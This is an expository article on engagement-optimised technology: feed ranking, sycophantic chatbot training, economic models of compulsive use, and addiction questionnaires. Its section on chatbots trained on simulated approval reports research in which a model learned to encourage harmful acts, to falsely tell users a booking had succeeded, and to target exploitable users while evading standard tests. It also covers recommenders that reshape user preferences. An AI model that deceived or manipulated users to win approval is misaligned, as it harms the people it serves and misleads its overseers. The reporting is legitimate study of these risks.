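# Digital addiction, emotional dulling and conformity as harms of engagement-optimised technology

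## Engagement optimisation and the three harms attributed to it

Engagement optimisation is the practice of choosing what a system shows or says to increase measured use, such as clicks, watch time, messages or return visits. It shapes much of what people see on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and critics suspect that something similar now shapes the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. On social media the commercial motive is advertising. Companies tune feeds for longer sessions and more daily visits because they can sell that attention, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

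Critics say engagement optimisation makes people use technology compulsively, dulls their feelings, and makes them think and write alike. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre addresses the first harm in *Addictive online design* (2026), which links the business model to common design features and those features to problematic use, though it describes the second link as potential. Whether the links hold depends partly on how the systems work and partly on how the harms are defined.

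### How software ranks a feed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting what that person will do with each one. X has published much of its system's code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the 2025 version works. When someone opens the "For You" page, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the person is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking, replying or reposting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to score the post. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step mixes in advertisements.

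In symbols, a post's score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company puts on that action. Take two video clips and three actions, with invented numbers throughout:

| Clip | Click | Like | Watch to the end | Score with weights 1, 4, 2 | Score with weights 1, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
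| Strangers quarrelling in a car park | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.95 |

The holiday ranks first when likes carry a heavy weight, and the quarrel ranks first when finishing the clip does. The viewer and their predicted behaviour are the same in both columns. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting what users will do, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much each action is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes and can easily change.

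Platforms do change how they score engagement. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1.0 and a like for 0.5. By August 2026, Li and Gao note, X had cut the reply weight to 5.0. Facebook at one time gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, but cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this change in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). He also describes how YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, filled up with clickbait thumbnails, and switched to expected watch time.

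Companies predict small actions such as clicks and swipes because they can measure them within seconds, for every item. A company may care about revenue, or about whether its users are happy in a year's time, but the software can't use either to choose the next post. Narayanan argues that engagement is therefore a stand-in for the company's actual goals, and that its developers know it is an imperfect one. He also points out that the ranking code contains very little psychology. The software finds patterns in past behaviour, so if quarrels hold people's attention, it will rank them higher without anyone having decided to promote them.

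The last component is the A/B test, in which a company gives a change to a random subset of users, compares their behaviour with that of a control group, and usually keeps the change if its chosen metric rises. These tests can detect tiny differences. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by TikTok engineers led by Zhiwei Wang, describes a new method of finding candidate videos that raised engagement by 4.1484% in one content area and by 0.0111% in general. No user could notice the second increase, but a company that keeps hundreds of such changes will steadily shift its product towards whatever the metric measures.

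Testing can also lead a company to reject a change that users might have welcomed. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to demote posts that surveyed users had called "bad for the world". The first successful version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Facebook also found that extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, a decline that a two-week test would have missed.

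*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) notes that modern feeds optimise for more than engagement, but treats Twitter's feed as predominantly based on engagement signals. A result from Twitter may not carry over to a platform that uses a different mix of signals.

### How a chatbot learns to please

A chatbot writes its replies instead of picking them from a pool, so the pressure towards engagement comes through the way it is trained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct,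 helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Suppose a user shares a flawed business plan with a chatbot, which could either praise the plan or point out the flaw. Praise gets a thumbs-up within seconds, but the business fails eighteen months later and the failure is never recorded in the training data. Over millions of such conversations, the model learns to praise users whenever praise wins their approval. This tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give accurate answers or good advice is called sycophancy.

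In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said beforehand that its behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is less certain how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the signal that limited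 flattery.

OpenAI's account does not name time spent as a training signal. But training on users' approval of single replies may be enough to make a chatbot hard to put down, if people return to what pleases them. Companies can also select for heavier use after training, when they choose which model to release. OpenAI's pre-launch A/B tests measure "usage patterns" as well as ratings. A company that compares several candidate models and keeps the one with the most daily users has selected for daily use, even if no step of the training rewarded it. This matters most for companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, because pleasing the user is much of the product.

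### What would count as each harm

People use "addiction" for anything from a clinical disorder to a strong liking. A more useful category here is problematic use, which is use that a person both struggles to control and is harmed by, whether in sleep, work, relationships or health. It is broader than a clinical diagnosis, which has its own formal criteria. A woman who watches videos for four hours a day but stops when she means to and sleeps well is a heavy user. A man who unlocks his phone in every lift without thinking has a habit, meaning an action triggered by a cue, but it isn't problematic use if it does him no harm. Enjoyment is weak evidence either way, because how much people want an experience can differ from how much they like it.

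Asking people whether they are dependent does not settle the question either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, yet on average they disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, but session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Only five of the 74 reported using a chatbot for companionship. Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales fail to capture dependence as young adults experience it. But many of these people may have meant "dependent" in the everyday sense of frequent, convenient reliance, not addiction.

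Emotional dulling is a lasting drop in the strength or range of what a person feels, or in their response to what used to please or move them. It differs from sadness, since a grieving person may feel a great deal, while a dulled person may report less sadness as well as less joy. Boredom is usually a response to the current situation and lifts when something better turns up, whereas dulling persists. Dulling also differs from habituation, which is a weakening response to something encountered repeatedly. Someone who watches a hundred puppy clips in a row will care less about the hundredth, but if a real puppy still delights them the next morning, they have habituated to the clips rather than become emotionally dulled. A good test would therefore measure responses to things outside the feed and repeat the measurement after a break.

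Conformity means changing a judgement or behaviour to match that of other people, or of a machine treated as a social source. Persuasion can produce the same change through reasons. An experimenter can separate the two by telling participants what others think without giving them any arguments. Participants who still move towards the majority are conforming. If participants move only when they read the arguments, they are not conforming, no matter how many end up agreeing.

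Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what a population writes, believes or chooses, and it can happen without pressure on anyone. If a thousand applicants ask the same chatbot for a cover letter, they may send in similar letters without knowing about each other. Conformity can also occur without reducing variety. If the members of two hostile groups each follow their own group, they have all conformed, but the population is as divided as before.

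### Where the harms connect and where they pull apart

The three harms can be linked in a single account, parts of which are plausible. In this account, as people's response to each clip weakens, they watch more clips to get the same lift and lose control of their watching. Meanwhile, millions of people see the same few hits and come to share the same views. Attention on these platforms is very concentrated. On Twitter, according to a figure Narayanan cites, the top 1% of authors receive 80% of the views. But a person who has tired of a feed can also close it, and people who have seen the same post can draw opposite conclusions from it.

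Psychologists usually make nearly the opposite complaint about X, that it inflames people. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the posts in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they clashed with a user's values than if they agreed with them. People reply to what annoys them, and the ranking software treats the reply as interest. An earlier experiment, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced angry and partisan content, but it might reinforce echo chambers.

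Engagement-optimised technology could provoke outrage on screen and still dull people's emotions away from it. But anyone who claims both should explain how they fit together, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The claim that the technology causes conformity also needs explaining, because personalised feeds show people different things, which could drive them apart. Sycophantic chatbots agree with what their users already think, which may entrench a bad idea but is hardly pressure to agree with everyone else.

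### Three questions for every study

Studies of these harms may vary how much people use a technology, vary its design, or vary neither. A survey that finds lonelier people among heavy users varies neither, and the loneliness may have come first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and the longer break reduced loneliness slightly (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the reduction to the break, but the result does not implicate engagement optimisation. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and they described turning to other people for help they would otherwise have got from the software. An assistant not tuned for engagement could displace those conversations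 just as well by being useful.

An experiment on design changes the product while people keep using it. One such experiment, published in Nature and summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), involved nearly 5,000 X users and found that turning on the "For You" algorithm may shift political opinions in a conservative direction. This comes much closer to linking an effect to a choice the company made, but switching on a whole algorithm changes many things at once, including the supply of posts from strangers, the ranking weights and the filters. Outsiders can seldom isolate the effect of one of them. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. Design and behaviour also influence each other, since software trained on what people click will reflect their tastes as well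 as its owner's priorities.

*Did anyone measure the harm, or did people only report it?* Feelings have to be reported in some form, but a loneliness scale that people fill in before and after an experiment, without being asked what caused any change, is a measurement of a sort. If someone says a chatbot has made them lonely, that is testimony about a cause. Similarly, a young adult in the survey by Milton and colleagues had noticed their coding skills beginning to atrophy, which is useful to know but isn't equivalent to a coding test result.

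Statistical significance shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, not how large the difference is. With enough users, almost any difference will be statistically significant, as TikTok's 0.0111% was. Researchers often express size in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores in a group, so that they can compare effects measured on different scales. On a bell-shaped scale, a shift of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.5 SD to about the 69th. The smaller shift would be hard to notice in a friend, but across a billion users it could push many people past the point where they need help, if it is real and lasts.

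## Models of why maximising engagement could harm users

A company that judges its feed by how long people stay can make them worse off even if it means well. Suppose anything else a person could do this evening is worth 1 unit a minute to them. Feed A gives them 2 units a minute and they leave after 15 minutes, for a net gain of 15 units. Feed B gives them only 0.5 units a minute but keeps them for 60 minutes, for a net loss of 30 units. If the company ran an A/B test on time spent, it would choose feed B because people stay four times as long.

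The example only works if people keep using something that isn't worth their time. Companies that rank content by users' behaviour implicitly assume that this doesn't happen, and that what people do reveals what they want. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built models of how that assumption could fail.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host assumes the guest enjoyed the crisps and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach.

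Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a planning self. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it arrives, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The planning self decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may lose control later, and takes over again only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Let $v$ be the average value of an item to the planning self, and $W$ the value of spending that time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the planning self still wants more, and a probability $p$ that the item has hooked the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness". A visit then has two phases. While the planning self is still getting something out of the feed, the user sees $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v - W$ from each. After that the user keeps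 scrolling until an item fails to hook them, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average and costs $W$ each time. So

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Moreishness makes the session longer and the gain smaller. With invented values of $W = 1$, $v = 3$ and $q = 0.9$, the figures come out like this:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net gain to the user |
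|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

If a company raised moreishness, $p$, step by step, sessions would triple in length and then the user would leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with a net gain of exactly zero. They suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

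The company in this model wants its users to be happy, but it mistakes the time they spend for the value they get. Removing advertising would therefore not fix the problem. A browser plug-in built with good intentions would fail in the same way if it re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data.

Engagement can still be a good guide to user satisfaction. If a company improves the quality of its items, both rise. The most engaging feed can differ from the most satisfying one only if it is more moreish, or if it keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's gain.

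The model assumes, debatably, that the planning self's preferences are the person's real ones, so it counts only losses by the planning self's standards as harms. But someone who plans to read history every evening and watches comedy instead may be wrong about what they need after work.

The planner also correctly predicts what will happen, which makes feed B impossible, because no one who expected to lose 30 units would open it. Feed B is possible only if the user misjudges what will happen.

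### Habit, present bias and poor foresight

Present bias is the tendency to give the present moment extra weight over all later times. In the standard formula, a person choosing now values their options at

$$u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots)$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit at time $t$, $\delta$ is ordinary patience and $\beta$, which is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate. Suppose another half-hour of video is worth 4 units tonight and costs 6 in tiredness tomorrow, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. In the morning both amounts lie in the future and shrink equally, to 2 and 3, so the person plans an early night. At midnight the video is worth the full 4 and the tiredness still only 3, so they keep watching. Someone who sees this coming might leave the phone in the kitchen, while someone who doesn't will open the app for five minutes, as they did the night before.

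Habits add a link between one day's use and the next. In the model that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, apply to smartphones, past use builds up a stock of habit:

$$S(t+1) = r\,(S(t) + x(t))$$

Here $S$ is the stock, $x$ is use in the current period and $r$ is the share that carries over. If $r = 0.5$ and a person with no habit starts using an app for 10 units per period, their stock will be 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, approaching 10. If they stop, the stock halves every period. In the full model, a larger stock makes the app more appealing, so use would also rise above 10. Allcott and colleagues estimate $r$ at about 0.3 over three weeks, so most of the habit fades within a month of stopping. An extra minute a day for three weeks leads to about a third of a minute more per day over the next three weeks.

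A habit needn't be harmful. Someone who practises the piano every day wants to play more because they have played before, and is glad of it. In the older economic theory of "rational addiction", people take full account of how today's use will affect them later, so they are no worse off by their own standards. Habits become harmful when people are tempted or fail to look ahead. Allcott and colleagues model temptation as an extra desire at the moment of choice, which has much the same effect as present bias. They also allow for people who choose as if their habits would never change.

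Their participants, about 2,000 American adults, understood their habits well enough to predict fairly accurately how long the effect of a temporary cut in use would last. But when the researchers announced three weeks in advance that they would pay some of them to use their phones less, few cut down early, although doing so would have made the paid weeks easier. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people acted on only about 10% of the habit formation they could foresee, and underestimated temptation by about 25%. If so, telling people that apps are habit-forming may achieve little, since they already know. In the model, self-control problems account for 31% of use of the apps studied, but this figure depends on assumptions about how habits decay.

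### Wanting without liking

In both models, a person can enjoy every minute of a two-hour session and still regret it. A theory from drug research describes a different failure, in which people pursue something they no longer much enjoy.

Robinson and Berridge (1993) sought to explain why people with drug addictions keep seeking a drug after they have stopped expecting much pleasure from it, even when they lose their jobs and families over it. They proposed that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they trace wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, a chemical messenger. Liking, the pleasure of having the reward, comes from smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine. In some people, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive for a long time, which is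 called sensitisation. The drug and its cues then trigger stronger wanting, but the drug doesn't become more enjoyable.

Some phone use appears to fit this theory. A red notification badge looks like a cue, and many people have checked an app and got nothing from it. Berridge and Robinson say that the theory's scope is expanding to include behavioural addictions, which involve no drug. But their more recent review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), still describes the lasting change as drug-induced and as something to which only some individuals are vulnerable. Drugs such as amphetamine act on dopamine chemically, whereas a video reaches the brain through the eyes and ears.

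The theory makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that wanting and liking can diverge. This happens with ordinary rewards as well as drugs, so it is reasonable to look for a gap between them in app users, and researchers have since measured both in trials of chatbots. The second claim, that an app sensitises the brain, is much stronger. To support it, a study would have to show that users' urge to respond to the app's cues grows with use while their enjoyment doesn't, and that the urge persists after a long break. Frequent checking is weak evidence because an ordinary habit would produce it too. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly caution that moreishness, as they model it, lacks some features of addiction, such as the way past consumption changes the body.

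A gap between wanting and liking differs from emotional dulling, because someone may crave an app that bores them and still take delight in their children.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

The models so far treat the user's tastes as fixed, but a recommender system might also increase engagement by changing them. Suppose a company scores its news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The software can raise its score by learning more about its readers or by making them easier to predict. It might drive away moderate readers, whose clicks are hard to predict, or show readers so much about one topic that they lose interest in others. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that the score rewards both methods equally because it measures only the result.

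Whether software learns the second route depends on how its developers train it. A system trained only on the next click isn't rewarded for making later clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues added an outer layer of training to a simulated news site, running 20 recommenders in parallel and periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. Accuracy improved, and readers' interests shifted faster and further than without the outer layer. The simulation included some drift by design, because seeing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that a training method can amplify drift, but it is weak evidence of how far real readers drift. However, a company that runs rival versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the best performer is doing something similar by hand.

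*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. In the simulation, users gradually adopted tastes that the feed made convenient to hold. The planner earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored users' choices by their original tastes, the planner scored −0.08 and the short-sighted system 1.99. The planner had led users to engage with items they would originally have found worthless. A third version, penalised for shifting tastes, scored 6.21 by the original tastes, but its engagement was 5.28, so a company would have to accept lower engagement to use it.

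Carroll and colleagues chose to simulate users who behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes, so manipulating them towards those tastes raised engagement. This may not be true of real platforms, and the researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

It is also hard to say which changes in people's preferences are unwanted. A listener who comes to love jazz through a music app may be grateful for the change. Judging the app by the listener's original tastes would count this as a loss, while judging it by their new tastes would excuse any successful manipulation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want. All eight either risk encouraging unwanted influence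 or are too cautious.

### Feedback that narrows choice

People's choices can become more alike even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose two equally good songs appear on the same day and one happens to get the first few plays. A recommender that ranks by popularity will put that song higher, so more people will play it, and the software will count those plays as further evidence that people prefer it.

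Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose preferences never changed. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its position in the list, so an item in tenth place kept only about 16% of its appeal. The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, a random one, and an ideal one based on users' true preferences. They measured how much pairs of users overlapped in what they consumed. Because people with similar tastes should end up with similar items, they counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

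Training each recommender once made users slightly more alike than their preferences warranted, but this excess similarity soon faded. When recommenders were repeatedly retrained on behaviour they had already influenced, all four common types produced excess similarity, and users gained nothing from it. Ranking by popularity had the largest effect across the population. The users who lost most tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to another user's.

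The homogenisation came from software learning from its own effects. It wasn't conformity, because the simulated users had no information about each other's choices and no preference for matching them. It also doesn't depend on tuning for engagement, so a public library that recommended books in this way could have the same problem.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, extended the argument to chatbots. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their trip was booked, because they couldn't see the error and gave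 good news better ratings.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and behaved well with nearly everybody else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying to them.

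The users were all simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but it did not measure how common they are. The training also rewarded users' approval of short exchanges, not the time they spent. When the researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

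Since then, developers have met a milder version of the problem with real users. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot built to be engaging, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Both predictions tracked the team's main measure of quality, but they made poor training targets. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a chat, while saying thanks or good night, so a model trained on those clicks would learn to flatter. The team now uses the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. This makes the predictions harder to exploit than training on them directly would, but the ranking still favours replies that keep people talking.

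### When the risk of losing users helps

Companies have a reason to limit their pursuit of engagement, since people who regret the time they spend may leave. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) models this risk, which it describes as under-explored, with a recommender that earns nothing more from a user once poor suggestions have driven them away. Personalisation can also leave people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others.

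In the two-selves model, users' ability to leave limits the harm but doesn't ensure that they benefit. People who can foresee the outcome never end up with less than zero net benefit, but a company that maximises session length will keep them at zero. To do better they need a better alternative, and a rival that also maximises session length may not be one. If a teenager's friends all make their plans on one app, time away from it is worth less to her, so she will put up with a worse feed. Some people also visit without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of posts shared into other apps, which bypass the planning self's choice to visit.

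Users can try to retrain the feed instead of leaving it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the two-selves model to people who steer an algorithm by choosing what to engage with, and studies how much foresight this takes. People with strong present bias most need to retrain their feeds but are likely to find it hardest. There is also a market for app blockers, which is unusual for a self-control problem, but Allcott and colleagues conclude that it leaves demand unmet.

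A company can test whether its feed is moreish by checking whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors, which would suggest that some people are getting hooked while others give up. It can also insert a pause and see how many people leave immediately, or ask people how satisfied they are. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down. But companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, and answers given right after a session, like thumbs-ups, can miss later harm. Minimising surveyed regret is also a poor goal, because a company could eliminate regret by driving all its users away.

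Optimising for retention, meaning whether people still use the product weeks or months later, corrects the problem when regret makes people leave and the company measures for long enough to notice. It would catch mistakes like Facebook's extra notifications, which raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. But people with a strong habit also come back, and retention figures alone don't show whether they are glad to. A longer horizon also reintroduces the problem that Carroll and colleagues simulated, because a system rewarded for next year's visits has more to gain from changing what its users want.

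## Questionnaires and interviews on compulsive use

According to the models, a feed or a chatbot could keep people for longer than they want to stay. Most researchers begin by asking real users whether this happens to them, usually with a questionnaire adapted from addiction research.

### Six symptoms and a score

The psychologist Mark Griffiths argued that a behavioural addiction has six components. The Bergen scale, originally written for Facebook and since adapted for other platforms, has one question for each. Paraphrased for Instagram, they look like this:

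| Component | Meaning | "In the past year, how often have you..." |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | spent a lot of time thinking about Instagram? |
| Tolerance | They need more of it for the same effect | felt an urge to use it more and more? |
| Mood modification | They use it to change how they feel | used it to forget your problems? |
| Relapse | They can't cut down | tried to cut down and failed? |
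| Withdrawal | They feel bad without it | become restless when you couldn't use it? |
| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of their life | used it so much that your work or studies suffered? |

People answer each of the six questions from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which used the Instagram version, gives 24 as the threshold for addictive behaviour.

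A high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis. The nearest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, in the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11. Diagnosis requires that people lose control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and carry on despite harm. The pattern typically has to last 12 months. The American manual, DSM-5, includes internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, with a threshold of five out of nine criteria.

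Neither manual includes social media addiction, as the psychologist Esther Rincón points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). Chatbot addiction isn't an official diagnosis either. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review from May 2026, compares some users' behaviour to addiction but says it may not be clinically diagnosable.

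### Where to draw the line

Estimates of how many people are addicted depend heavily on the cut-off score. If scores on the Bergen scale followed a bell curve with an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 5, a cut-off of 24 would label about 2% of people addicted, while a cut-off of 19 would label about 16% of the same population addicted.

Adding up the answers can also pick out the wrong people. Consider two invented Instagram users, a wedding photographer who loves the app and a student who is failing her course because of it:

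| | Salience | Tolerance | Mood | Withdrawal | Relapse | Conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Student | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

A cut-off of 24 identifies neither the photographer nor the student. A cut-off of 20 identifies only the photographer, as does a rule that requires a score of at least 3 on four of the questions. But only the student has problematic use, since she can't cut down and her studies are suffering. A rule closer to the ICD-11 criteria, requiring high scores for both relapse and conflict, would identify her and not the photographer.

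Screening errors matter most when a problem is rare. If 20 people in 1,000 have a serious problem, a questionnaire might correctly flag 18 of them and wrongly flag 49 (5%) of the other 980. A researcher who counted everyone flagged would report a rate of 6.7% when the true rate was 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would not have the problem.

### Feeling addicted and having symptoms

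Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users to compare how addicted they felt with the symptoms they reported, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). The sample was roughly representative, with an average age of 44. About 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

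Anderson thinks the true rate is even lower. He says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that a professional would probably not diagnose everyone in the at-risk group, and he considers "habit" a more useful word for most people's use. But the estimate is imprecise, because 2% of the 380 participants is about eight people. The sample was also middle-aged. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, wanted it repeated with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most.

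Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage people to overestimate their addiction. They found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit" in three years of American news coverage. The count shows that journalists prefer the first phrase, but it doesn't show that readers learned from them to call themselves addicted.

A second study, of 824 Instagram users, gave better evidence that the label itself has an effect. The researchers prompted one group to think of their use as an addiction before answering questions about it. That group felt less in control of their use than the others, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. If the feeling lasts, calling a habit an addiction could make it harder to break. But the study measured how people felt just after a single prompt, and a brief loss of confidence may not change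 how much anyone uses Instagram the following week.

### How well people know their own use

Many surveys also ask people how long they spend online, and the answers are unreliable. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with logs of their actual use. The estimates correlated only moderately with logged use, and scores on scales of problematic use correlated with it even more weakly.

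People can use an app heavily without having a problem, so the weak link between the scales and the logs does not necessarily mean the scales are faulty. Errors in estimated time are more serious. Random errors make a real link between use and distress look weaker than it is. If unhappy people also tend to overestimate their screen time, perhaps because they feel guilty about it, heavy users will appear unhappier in a survey even if the logs show no link between use and unhappiness.

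People may misjudge what they use a chatbot for as well as how much they use it. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students by Zhang and colleagues, in which conversation logs showed 92.9% behaving towards a chatbot in companionship-like ways, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of the gap depends on what the researchers counted as companionship-like, since many people thank a chatbot without thinking of it as a friend. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt the low share of self-described dependent users in the survey by Milton and colleagues who reported using chatbots for company.

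### What chatbot users describe

The most detailed accounts of compulsive chatbot use come from people who discussed it online. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 794 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, dating from ChatGPT's release to April 2025. Three coders analysed the 334 they judged relevant and distinguished three types of addiction.

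The largest group, with 125 entries, described absorption in role-play. Users invented characters and plots, often involving celebrities or television figures, and some had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they found chatbots. Another 86 entries described a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, often for a lonely user. Only 13 described compulsive questioning, in which people kept asking a chatbot for information and told themselves they were being productive. The remaining entries had no clear type.

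Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Among these, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, found nothing else exciting, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. This resembles emotional dulling as well as addiction, although depression could cause the same loss of interest and may have come first.

Shen and colleagues conclude that chatbot addiction exists as a distinct phenomenon, partly because the symptoms match Griffiths's components. But the coders used those components as categories, which made some match likely. Shen and colleagues didn't find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time, but some users had opened more conversations or turned to chatbots for more kinds of task. The researchers suggest that this may be another form of tolerance, but people also do this with any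 tool they find useful.

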